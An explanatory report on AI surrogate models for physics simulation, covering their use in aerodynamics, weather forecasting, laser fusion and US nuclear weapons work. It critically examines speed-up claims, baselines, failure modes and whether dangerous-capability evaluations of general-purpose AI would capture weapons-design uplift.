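# AI surrogates for physics simulation in weapons design: the public evidence and whether safety evaluations cover it

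## Background: simulation, surrogate models and capability evaluations

A physics simulation computes how a physical system behaves by solving equations numerically, which can be slow. Engineers can fit a faster model, called a surrogate, to the simulation's inputs and outputs, then query it instead of running the simulation again. Car makers, aircraft designers and weapons programmes all use surrogates. According to *AI*, the US Department of Energy's overview of its national-security work, surrogates are "dramatically speeding up" the simulations behind the country's nuclear stockpile.

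AI safety testing has mostly developed around dangers other than physics simulation for weapons design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, covers criminal content, influence operations, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks in its chapters on malicious use. None of these chapters is about nuclear weapons or conventional weapons, meaning missiles, drones, bombs and any others outside the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) group. However, according to the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, leads the government's testing of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. Whether faster simulation is a serious weapons risk, and whether existing tests would detect it,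 both depend on the kind of AI used.

### What a physics simulation computes

To simulate airflow over a wing, an engineer supplies the shape, divides the surrounding air into a mesh of small cells, chooses the equations to solve, and sets the speed and angle of the oncoming air. The program starts with an initial guess at the pressure and velocity in every cell. It calculates how far that guess violates the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, corrects it, and repeats until the imbalance is close to zero. It then adds up the pressure and friction over the wing's surface to get lift and drag.

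Turbulence is what makes this expensive. Eddies in the air span a huge range of sizes, and resolving all of them around a full aircraft is beyond even the largest supercomputers, so engineers approximate the small ones. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025), in *Fluid Intelligence*, put representative numbers on what remains. The cost of one run is roughly

cells × time steps × operations per cell per step

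and for a detailed simulation of a car or aeroplane at low speed they assume 500 million cells, 200,000 steps and 2,800 operations, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations in all. On their assumptions that comes to six and a half hours on a single NVIDIA GB200, a data-centre chip. A cheaper method, which solves only for the average flow, needs about half an hour.

In practice, simulation often takes longer than these estimates. Cleaning up the digital drawing of a complicated object so that a program can mesh it can take weeks of manual work. A detailed run for one car design can occupy a large computing cluster for hours or days, according to *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025). Nuclear weapons simulations are at the slow end of the range. The NNSA used to run around one advanced simulation a month, according to *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and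 Computing Team*, an award profile from Service to America Medals. With El Capitan, a supercomputer in service at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory since 2024, the agency can run hundreds a year.

Designers also rarely want just one run. *Ground-Wing* (2026), a dataset of racing-car wings, notes that motorsport teams go through hundreds of shapes within a few months. Each new shape requires another full simulation.

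### How a surrogate takes the simulation's place

In *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built surrogates for airliner wings. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Technical University of Munich, generated 4,239 wing shapes and paired each with eight combinations of flight speed and angle. Simulations ran for more than four months on a 160-core cluster and produced 28,856 usable results, each recording pressure and friction across the wing's surface. The team then trained neural networks to predict those surface values from shape, speed and angle without solving the flow equations.

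Training took between 13 and 38 hours on one graphics card, so nearly all the computing went into generating the data. Yang and colleagues held back a tenth of the wing shapes as a test. On those, the two better networks' predictions differed from the simulated drag coefficient by about 0.00025 on average. According to Ashton and colleagues, a trained surrogate of this general type produces a result in under a second, while a conventional simulation takes many hours. Such a comparison leaves out the months spent generating the data.

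A surrogate copies its simulation, mistakes included. Write S for the real flow, R for the simulation and M for the surrogate. The triangle inequality then gives

‖S − M‖ ≤ ‖S − R‖ + ‖R − M‖

More training data from the same simulation shrinks only the last term. The gap between simulation and reality stays where it was.

Validation means checking a model's predictions against real experiments, and a high score against held-back simulations does not replace it. The surrogate in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) learned from 2,300 simulations of a NASA research airliner and reproduced the simulated forces almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 (1 is an exact match). It still did not match the wind-tunnel data, so the researchers had to train a separate correction network on pressure measurements from the tunnel.

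The other persistent weakness is extrapolation, which means using a model on cases unlike those it learned from. The *SuperWing* networks did well on two benchmark wings with more complicated profiles than any in the training set, but both were still swept airliner wings. The training data covers speeds from 0.75 to 0.90 times the speed of sound, far below hypersonic flight, which begins at about five times the speed of sound. The published tests give no reason to trust the networks at hypersonic speeds.

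Even small differences in simulation set-up cause problems for surrogates. Ashton and colleagues compare two public datasets that simulate the same basic car body with different meshes, wheels and turbulence methods. The drag values overlap so little that a surrogate trained on both might be no more useful than one trained on either alone. Salesses and Sainvitu (2026) won a competition to predict the pressure and friction on a NASA airliner model, but in *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* they describe accurate surrogates for realistic aircraft as hard to build, partly because training data is scarce.

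### Surrogates, general-purpose models and agents

Discussion of "AI for weapons design" tends to run together three quite different things.

A surrogate is nearly always a specialised model, meaning an AI model built for one scientific or engineering task. It takes numbers as input and returns numbers. It cannot read a question or write a program, and it never refuses a request, because it has no information about what the numbers are for. It can also be very small. For example, the *SuperWing* networks have between 4 and 9 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The organisations that own the simulation data usually build the surrogates. These are university groups, aerospace and car companies, software firms and, for warheads, government laboratories.

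Surrogates vary just as much in who holds them and who could build similar ones. Anyone can download the *SuperWing* data. As far as outsiders can tell, a surrogate fitted to warhead simulations stays inside the laboratory that made it. Cost is a barrier to building broad surrogates, but much less so for narrow ones. Ashton and colleagues estimate that a model covering a wide range of airflow problems would need about $10 million of simulation and $0.4 million of training.

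General-purpose models can do many kinds of task. The most familiar are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, whereas a surrogate learns to reproduce continuous quantities such as pressure. A language model can explain why airliners have swept-back wings and suggest a textbook formula for drag, but on its own it does not solve for the flow around a particular wing. A fairly small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download and run.

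An AI agent is a general-purpose model that plans and acts with tools, for example by writing code and running simulations. *AutoFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) describes an agent for OpenFOAM, a free airflow simulation program. A user types a request in plain language, and the agent writes the input files, runs the simulation, scores the result and tries again. The two developers work at small firms in India and Germany rather than at leading AI companies, and they started from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

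An agent like this saves expert labour but does not make the simulation itself any faster. Savings in labour and simulation time can add up, since an agent can also call a surrogate or run the simulations needed to fit one. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design* (2025) combines agents with aerodynamic surrogates for car styling.

The agents' abilities keep changing. Early in the year, *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that a general coding agent could complete simulations of two-dimensional flow around single obstacles. By November, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, had criticized most tests of such agents for using tutorial-level cases and mainly checking whether the program ran to the end. They found that simulations that finish often fail their accuracy criteria. A novice may not be able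 to tell whether a finished run is correct, so agents probably help people with some training more than they help beginners.

These distinctions matter for safety testing. Bengio and colleagues limit their assessment to general-purpose AI, which by definition excludes most surrogates. An evaluator who questions a chatbot learns something about the chatbot and possibly about agents built on it, but nothing about a surrogate on a laboratory's own computers.

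### Why nuclear weapons states came to depend on simulation

During the Cold War the United States checked its warheads by exploding them, at the peak about once a week. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on explosive tests in 1992, President Clinton extended it, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the programme that replaced testing. Victor Reis ran defence programmes at the Department of Energy at the time and chaired the group that planned the replacement. The group drew on the three US weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which are rival design laboratories, and Sandia, which concentrates on weapons engineering. It proposed stockpile stewardship, which maintains warheads without explosive tests, largely through simulation and experiment.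 The planners estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best machines of 1993, before the last people with experience of underground testing retired. When the Senate considered the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, Henry Kissinger and two other former senior officials wrote that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term, and the Senate declined to ratify the treaty.

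The NNSA still carries out subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and by law it must stay ready to resume underground testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the vast majority of warheads in the stockpile date from the testing era. Simulations of them can therefore be compared with real explosions. A warhead that departed a long way from those designs would have no such test record, and simulating it would be closer to extrapolation.

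Other nuclear-armed states are in much the same position. All except North Korea observe a voluntary moratorium, and NTI's tutorial *Nuclear Testing*, last updated in 2023, lists no test by any of them since 1998. That restraint now looks less secure. Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, October 2026) describes US accusations, not independently confirmed, that China and Russia have conducted very low-yield tests, and President Trump's threat to resume American tests in response. If explosive testing did return, states would presumably depend less on simulation, though modellers would also have new test data to validate against.

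### What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a believable route to harm. A high score alone does not show this, so the evaluator has to name the harm, the people who might attempt it, what they already have, and which obstacle the model removes.

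The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers can estimate it with a controlled trial that compares a group given the model with a group denied it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that some companies base their danger thresholds on this method. The result depends heavily on what the trial counts as success. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the practical work in a laboratory, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed it.

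Uplift also varies by field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared groups with and without a model and found the most worrying uplift in radiological tasks and the least in biological ones, so a reassuring result in one field is weak evidence about another.

How much a surrogate helps also depends on who uses it. The likeliest user of a weapons surrogate is a state with its own simulation codes and specialists, although most public worry is about the lone novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that in biology, states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with trained staff, private data and advanced equipment. The same reasoning seems to apply to simulation, where a trial with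 novices would miss the gain to states.

Capability, access and intent are separate questions. Capability is what the model can do. Access is who can obtain the model and whatever else the harm requires. In CSIS's example, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. Intent is what the people involved want, which an evaluation of the model cannot reveal. The *SuperWing* surrogates are capable within their range and open to all, but hardly anyone has a harmful use for them. Access to a surrogate for warhead simulations is tightly restricted, but the government laboratory that holds it works on nuclear weapons openly and lawfully. Whether that work is dangerous depends on the state concerned and what faster design would let it do.

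## How to check a claim that a surrogate makes simulation faster

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) lists claims that surrogates solve fluid equations anywhere from 19% to a million times faster. Such figures usually compare one query to the surrogate with one run of the simulation program. A design team cares more about the time from a rough idea to a design that holds up in tests, which surrogates tend to shorten by much less.

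### From sample runs to a confirmed design

A car maker might want a body with less drag. Its engineers describe the body with a few adjustable numbers, such as roof height and overall length, and run the simulator on a spread of combinations. They fit a surrogate to the results and test it on shapes they held back. Then they run an optimiser, a program that uses earlier scores to propose new shapes, and use the surrogate to score the many candidates. They run the best few through the simulator, then build a physical model of the winner and test it in a wind tunnel.

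A speed-up claim that rests on held-back shapes alone has passed only the easiest check, since those shapes test the surrogate only across the sampled range. The repeat runs show whether it still agrees with the simulator at the shapes the search picked, which often lie near the edge of that range. The wind tunnel provides the validation.

The choice of sample shapes matters as much as their number. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates trained on 500 shapes each. Random sampling produced physically unrealistic shapes, and the surrogate learned little from them. The surrogate trained on plausible shapes from a generative model agreed closely with the simulator (R² of about 0.96) along the path the optimiser took. Agreement along that path is more informative than agreement on a random test set, because the search relies on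 the predictions made along the path.

### The main kinds of surrogate

A Gaussian process interpolates between known runs, assuming that the simulator's output varies smoothly. It returns an error estimate with every prediction and can work with a few dozen runs. Standard fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting large datasets is slow. Ordinary neural networks can handle far more data but give no error estimate unless someone adds one.

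A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example a car's surface to the pressure at every point on it. The same trained operator can work on coarser or finer grids. Huang and Stuart (2026) point out in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* that this flexibility does not by itself mean the operator needs less computation than a conventional solver.

Physics foundation models are the newest kind of surrogate. Developers pretrain them on simulations of many physical systems, then fine-tune them on a smaller set from the problem they want to solve. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) gives Poseidon (2024) and Walrus (2025) as prominent examples. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) tested Walrus on the turbulent mixing that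 follows when a heavy fluid sits on top of a lighter one, a flow missing from its pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, Walrus got neither the structure of the flow nor any of the standard measurements right. After fine-tuning on three simulations or fewer, it reproduced both. The benefit of fine-tuning varies a lot by task. In *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026), it cut one model's error about fifteenfold on one benchmark but only about twofold on another.

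Pretraining can also take little compute. *SimpFlow* (Li and Xiao, 2026) pretrained a surrogate on about 9,000 shapes using simplified physics that ignores viscosity, at about a tenth of a second per example. Across five flow problems, the pretrained surrogate needed 35–68% fewer full simulations to match one trained from scratch.

### What the whole search costs

Suppose a team wants to examine N candidate designs and each simulator run costs c. Simulating all of them costs

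N·c

With a surrogate, the bill becomes

n·c + T + N·s + k·c

where n is the number of training runs, T the cost of fitting, s the cost of one surrogate query and k the number of runs that confirm the best candidates. Huang and Stuart use the same sum without the last term.

In a hypothetical design search, a simulator run takes 10 hours and a surrogate query takes 0.01 seconds, so a query is 3.6 million times faster than a run. The team considers 100,000 candidates, which would take a million hours with the simulator alone. With the surrogate, 2,000 training runs take 20,000 hours, fitting takes 100 hours, simulator runs to confirm 200 designs take 2,000 hours, and all 100,000 queries take about 17 minutes. The total is roughly 22,100 hours, so the whole search is about 45 times faster.

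A quicker surrogate would barely help, because even if fitting and queries took no time, the gain could not exceed N/(n + k), which is 45.5 here. The gain also applies only to the search, which is one part of any engineering programme.

Simulating all 100,000 candidates is also a weak baseline, because a competent engineer would not do it. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) explains that adjoint methods, for example, calculate how drag responds to every design variable at once, and that the computation required depends only weakly on the number of variables. If a good optimiser finds an equally good design in 3,000 simulator runs, it needs 30,000 hours, and the surrogate's speedup falls to about 1.4 times.

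| Approach (invented numbers) | Simulator runs per search | Hours per search | Gain over simulating everything | Gain over the good optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate every candidate | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Good optimiser, no surrogate | 3,000 | 30,000 | 33 | 1 |
| Surrogate, used for one search | 2,200 | 22,100 | 45 | 1.4 |
| Surrogate, used for ten searches | 400 | 4,010 | 249 | 7.5 |

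The last row shows that reuse makes a big difference, provided all ten searches stay within the range of the original training data. A laboratory that simulates one kind of experiment for years, as the US weapons laboratories do in fusion research, may get that much use from a surrogate, but a firm designing something unusual probably won't. Ashton and colleagues note that most current fluid datasets also fix the turbulence model and the meshing method, so changing either may require new runs.

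Reducing the computation needed to generate training data also helps. If Li and Xiao's savings carried over to the invented example, n would fall from 2,000 to between 640 and 1,300, and the good optimiser would need two to three and a half times as much computation as a single search with the surrogate.

In the passenger-car task in *ShapeBench*, for example, one simulation takes about 90 processor-hours and one surrogate query takes 0.02, a 4,500-fold difference. But the dataset used to build the surrogate contains 12,000 simulations, which is roughly 1.1 million processor-hours. A search with 3,000 evaluations, the budget in the benchmark's sample code, would take 270,000 processor-hours on the simulator directly. The surrogate saves processor time only after about four searches, or more if simulations are run to confirm its results.

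A surrogate can shorten waiting time, which the formula doesn't measure. On a big enough cluster, all 2,000 training runs can go at once, while many optimisers need one result before they can choose the next shape. A team with computers to spare could therefore finish much earlier with a surrogate, even if it used no less computing in total.

### FourCastNet and later weather models

The best-known speed-up claim comes from weather forecasting. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) presented a neural network that forecasts global weather and reported that it was about 45,000 times faster than conventional models. A follow-up with the same main title (Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure to 80,000.

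The first number came from an estimate for an ensemble of 100 slightly different one-day forecasts. The physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) would need 984,000 node-seconds, where a node-second is one second of work by one machine in a cluster. FourCastNet needed 7 node-seconds at its own resolution of 30 km. Because the physics model ran at 18 km, the team estimated that FourCastNet would need 22 node-seconds at that resolution. Dividing 984,000 by 22 gives about 45,000.

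Nobody had trained an 18 km version of the network, so the team timed the existing one on interpolated data. The "nodes" were also different machines. The physics model's node had two ordinary processors, while the network's had four A100 graphics chips. The physics model also produced about ten times as many variables and was generally more accurate. Pathak and colleagues disclosed all of this and said they were not offering a definitive like-for-like comparison, but the speedup figure has been repeated more widely than these caveats.

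AI forecasting has since become routine. ECMWF (2025) put a 51-member AI ensemble into daily service on 1 July 2025. It runs over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy, whereas Pathak and colleagues had estimated 12,000 times less. Its resolution is 31 km, coarser than the physics ensemble's 9 km, and it still takes its starting conditions from a physics-based process. NOAA, the US weather agency, deployed its own AI model in December. That model needs about 0.3% of the computing of the conventional one and finishes a 16-day forecast in around 40 minutes, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

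Accuracy has been better than sceptics expected. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports medium-range errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables. But ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble does worse high in the atmosphere. NOAA (2025) found better forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks but somewhat worse forecasts of intensity.

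Weather is close to the ideal case for the formula. A public reconstruction of global weather since 1979 already existed, so n·c was zero for FourCastNet. Training used about as much energy as one 10-day, 50-member forecast by the physics model. N keeps growing because people want a new forecast every few hours. The designer of a new object rarely has any of these advantages.

### Weak baselines

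A surrogate can also look fast because the simulator it is compared with is slow. McGreivy and Hakim, both then at Princeton, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

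They then applied two rules to the 76 papers. First, the comparison has to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, since any simulator can run faster at lower accuracy, for example by using a lower resolution. Second, the conventional method has to be efficient for that problem. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

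McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons in ten papers using a stronger conventional method, which beat the machine-learning method in seven of them. One well-known speed-up fell from the reported thousandfold to sevenfold. Another method, reported to be up to 80 times faster, was slightly slower. The ten papers are not a random sample, since most were highly cited and covered simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

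Negative results are rare in this literature. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative ones.

The review excludes weather, the averaged-flow and large-eddy methods that engineers use for cars and aircraft, and surrogates that predict summary quantities such as drag. The 79% figure therefore does not carry over to most of the surrogates a design team would use, but it is still a good reason to ask what the baseline was before believing a large speedup.

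Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) treats the episode as a standard example of how weak baselines and incomplete accounting of compute produce exaggerated claims. New head-to-head tests have produced conflicting results. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025), a neural operator generalised less well than a numerical solver, but *FD-Bench* (2025) found a neural operator faster and more accurate than conventional solvers at reduced resolution. Reducing the resolution is in the spirit of McGreivy and Hakim's first rule, but it is less clear whether those solvers were efficient enough to meet the second.

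Huang and Stuart help explain the disagreement. They compared neural operators with a suitable conventional solver on each of three problems: flow through porous ground, a two-dimensional turbulent flow, and airflow around cars. They did not count the computation needed to generate training data and fit the operators, which favours the surrogate. The operators took less time on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the conventional solvers did better on all three at high accuracy, largely because the operators could not reach it.

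Adding training data reduced the error slowly. On the porous-ground problem, doubling the training runs from 4,000 to 8,000 cut the error only from 0.56% to 0.49%. The error fell roughly as the number of runs to the power −0.30, so halving it would take about ten times as many runs. In the invented example, with a tenfold increase in n, the surrogate would need nearly seven times as much computing as the good optimiser.

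For cars, the operator's average error in surface pressure was about 12%. A conventional run with a similar error took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. Huang and Stuart used different reference solutions for the two errors, so the match is only approximate. An error of that size may be acceptable for sorting early sketches, but it makes the operator much less useful for choosing between two nearly identical final candidates.

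### How surrogates fail, and how it shows

The most familiar problem is extrapolation to cases unlike the training data. A surrogate's output doesn't show when this is happening, and an average error can hide it. In Huang and Stuart's car test, some errors were much larger than most, and the worst prediction was for a relatively tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over the bonnet.

Record-breaking weather has become the main public test of extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models predict record heat, cold and wind less well than physics models, while other studies found AI equal or slightly better on extremes (*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, 2026). According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues took their result as evidence of a structural limit on extrapolation.

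That interpretation now looks doubtful. These AI models forecast an average over possible outcomes, and even a perfect average will be too low if the test includes only events that turned out extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compared full ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures were above every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. After a simple statistical correction, the physics ensemble matched WeatherNext 2 on this measure, but not on others. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which judges forecasts by the information they contain, also finds that the AI models do better on records.

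So surrogates can predict some events beyond the historical record, but it is unclear how far this applies to design. Wessel and colleagues define a record separately for each place, month and hour, so a temperature that is unprecedented in London in July may still be in the training set because it is ordinary in Madrid. A new kind of vehicle, however, can be unlike everything in the training set.

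When experiments are scarce, errors shared by the surrogate and the simulator may go unnoticed. For example, simulation and experiment have disagreed for decades about the mixing flow that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied. Most experiments give a growth rate of 0.06–0.07, while idealised simulations give 0.02–0.03. The team fine-tuned Walrus only on simulations, then gave it the first few frames of an experiment, and it predicted a late-stage growth rate near 0.07.

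This is an impressive result, and it complicates the idea that a surrogate inherits its simulator's errors. But the disagreement seems to come largely from idealised starting conditions, and here the model received real ones. The model also did not match the early stage of the experiment, and the team could recognise success only because they had laboratory measurements. A handful of experiments supports only a weak conclusion. Even if ten out of ten agree with a surrogate, a true failure rate as high as 26% is still within the usual 95% confidence limit.

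Searching makes errors worse because it favours candidates that the surrogate overrates. If all 100,000 candidates are equally good and the surrogate's errors are random, independent and normally distributed, the candidate that looks best is the one with the largest error in its favour. That error will be about 4.4 standard deviations on average, so a surrogate with a typical error of 1% would overrate the winner by more than 4%. Real errors are often larger for designs unlike the training data, and an optimiser can end up choosing such designs.

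In the car task in *ShapeBench*, every optimiser found a design with very low predicted drag, but the cars had visibly unrealistic, drooping rears. Fazliani and colleagues could not run the new shapes through the original simulator because the data came as fixed files under a restricted commercial licence. They suggest requiring a minimum ground clearance at the rear to rule out such shapes.

Airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, are easier to check. Three studies used the same surrogate, NeuralFoil, which imitates XFOIL, a quick airfoil program. Its average drag error is as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow. When Fazliani and colleagues searched for the best ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate's prediction for the winning design was off by about 9%, and its predictions for some designs along the way were off by up to 18%. Part of this error arises because the ratio divides one prediction by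 another. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), an unrestricted search produced an airfoil whose upper surface crossed its lower one. XFOIL failed on 92% of the conditions tested, and the median error on the rest was 13%. Restricting the search to regions where the surrogate's confidence was high reduced the median error to 3.5%.

*NeuralFoil* (2025), written by the surrogate's developers, reports a better result. Airfoils found by searching with the surrogate performed about as well in XFOIL as those found by searching with XFOIL itself. Sensible limits on the shape seem to explain much of the difference. All three studies compare one program with another, so none shows how the airfoils would perform in a wind tunnel.

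A confidence limit is useful only if the confidence estimate is accurate. Conformal prediction is a popular way to get an accurate estimate. Researchers hold back some simulations, measure the surrogate's errors on them, and widen its intervals until they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) aimed for 90% and got 89.11% on two-dimensional steady problems. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) also aimed for 90%, for cars. The actual rate for drag varied between repeated trials with a standard deviation of 10.41 percentage points, which pooling the calibration data reduced to 3.10.

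The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-back ones, and designs found by an aggressive search often don't. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) addresses this for cars by checking before the search whether existing simulations cover the shape. If the prediction for the best design is still uncertain, the method runs new simulations around that design, updates the surrogate and searches again. Each extra run adds another c to the total, so a speed-up measured before this step will be too high.

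## What the US nuclear weapons laboratories have disclosed

The US weapons laboratories publish a lot about AI, but hardly any of the numbers they publish concern warheads. Officials have described what they hope AI will do for warhead design and claimed that it already helps. The measured results come mostly from laser fusion, which the laboratories can discuss openly. Since June 2026, officials have also promoted a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide as proof that AI speeds up nuclear weapons work.

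### Warheads: plans and assertions

In 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined several machine-learning efforts into a project called Vidya, funded by the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which develops stockpile simulations. The laboratory says its weapons planners want a "virtual design assistant" that would let one expert handle more of the design process, and that they aim to automate more of that process by 2030. Vidya's most concrete product was a neural network that keeps a simulation's mesh from tangling as material moves, so that designers don't have to stop and restart runs. The network saves labour but does not replace the full simulation, so it is not a surrogate. The laboratory wrote its description before El Capitan entered service and gave no figure for the time saved.

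*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), which the NNSA posted in 2024, contains the fullest plan. Its contributors work at the three weapons laboratories and the NNSA. They want AI to speed up the design of future warheads as well as the maintenance of old ones, and they list "outpacing competitor-nation programs" among the expected outcomes. Surrogates matter to the plan because they would let designers explore options that now require too much computing.

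The strategy's only speed figure is that surrogates have given answers "up to three orders of magnitude faster than direct numerical simulation", with limited loss of accuracy. Ahrens and colleagues don't name the simulation or give the error. The baseline is also ambiguous, because "direct numerical simulation" in fluid dynamics means the most computationally demanding method, which resolves every eddy, but here it may just mean running the usual program.

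Ahrens and colleagues write that an accurate surrogate model may need tens of thousands to millions of training samples. If each sample takes one simulation run, designers must query the model at least that many times before it saves any computing. The NNSA runs only hundreds of its most advanced simulations a year, so the training runs can't all be of that kind, since even 10,000 would take more than a decade. Presumably the surrogates imitate simulations that need less computing, or single materials and components.

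Ahrens and colleagues write that they have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. They plan to fill the gap with simulated data, which cannot correct the simulation's own errors. Until they can show that AI predictions deserve trust, they would limit AI to validated solutions or keep a person in the loop for high-consequence decisions. A more modest early project was a language model tuned on classified documents to help new designers learn what their predecessors had done.

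The Department of Energy says surrogates are "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations, which goes further than the strategy because it describes present use. But the department gives no figure or example, and its overview is more tentative about weapon design, where it says the NNSA is "exploring" AI and that it "may be possible" to field a new weapon much sooner.

In October 2025 David Beck, the nominee to run the NNSA's defence programmes, gave the Senate written answers about AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Beck said the NNSA was using AI to maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile, with applications in materials, design optimisation and manufacturing. Beck had worked on nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, so the answer deserves some weight, but Beck was not yet in the job and much of the testimony concerned the future. Beck expected AI to become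 "an indispensable tool" and promised to evaluate its use if confirmed.

The laboratories probably use surrogates on stockpile problems, since they have run related simulations for decades and a surrogate is worth building when it can be reused. There is no public information on how much time surrogates save them or whether one has ever changed a warhead design.

### Fusion surrogates and the ignition forecast

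In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a small fuel capsule until its atoms fuse. Livermore runs these experiments at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), partly to support stockpile stewardship. This research is the nearest public counterpart to warhead simulation, since the same laboratory studies both with large simulations and few experiments.

In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a surrogate for a fusion simulator in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The lead author, Rushil Anirudh, said in the laboratory's *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could hasten scientific discoveries* that a simulator run takes half an hour and a surrogate query takes a fraction of a second. That makes a query more than 1,800 times faster, not counting the simulator runs needed to train the surrogate. The surrogate's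 predictions were almost indistinguishable from the simulator's and more accurate than those of other surrogates.

The team scored the surrogate by how closely it matched the simulator, not experiments, so the headline's "outperform simulators" is misleading about accuracy. Timo Bremer, a co-author, acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand why NIF simulations and experiments disagree. The laboratory also reported that it was moving the method into "weapons physics design", which is probably the most specific public link between a named surrogate and weapons work.

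A better test came on 5 December 2022, when a NIF shot became the first fusion experiment to produce more energy than the laser delivered, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The following week, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, told reporters that forecasts "improved by machine learning" had put the chance of a net energy gain at more than 50%, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the abstract of a later talk, puts the forecast at around 50%, much higher than for any previous design.

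*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, gives a figure of 74%. The two figures may come from different versions of the forecast. The lower one is safer to credit because the director gave it within days of the shot. A single success is weak evidence for choosing between them, since it favours a 74% forecast over a 50% one by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.74 to 0.50).

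The ranking of designs is more persuasive than the percentage. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023), a Livermore conference abstract, also reports that analysis before the shot gave the new design a much higher chance of ignition, and it did ignite. Most surrogate papers lack this kind of validation. But the forecast combined simulations, past experiments and statistics, so outsiders can't tell how much the machine learning added.

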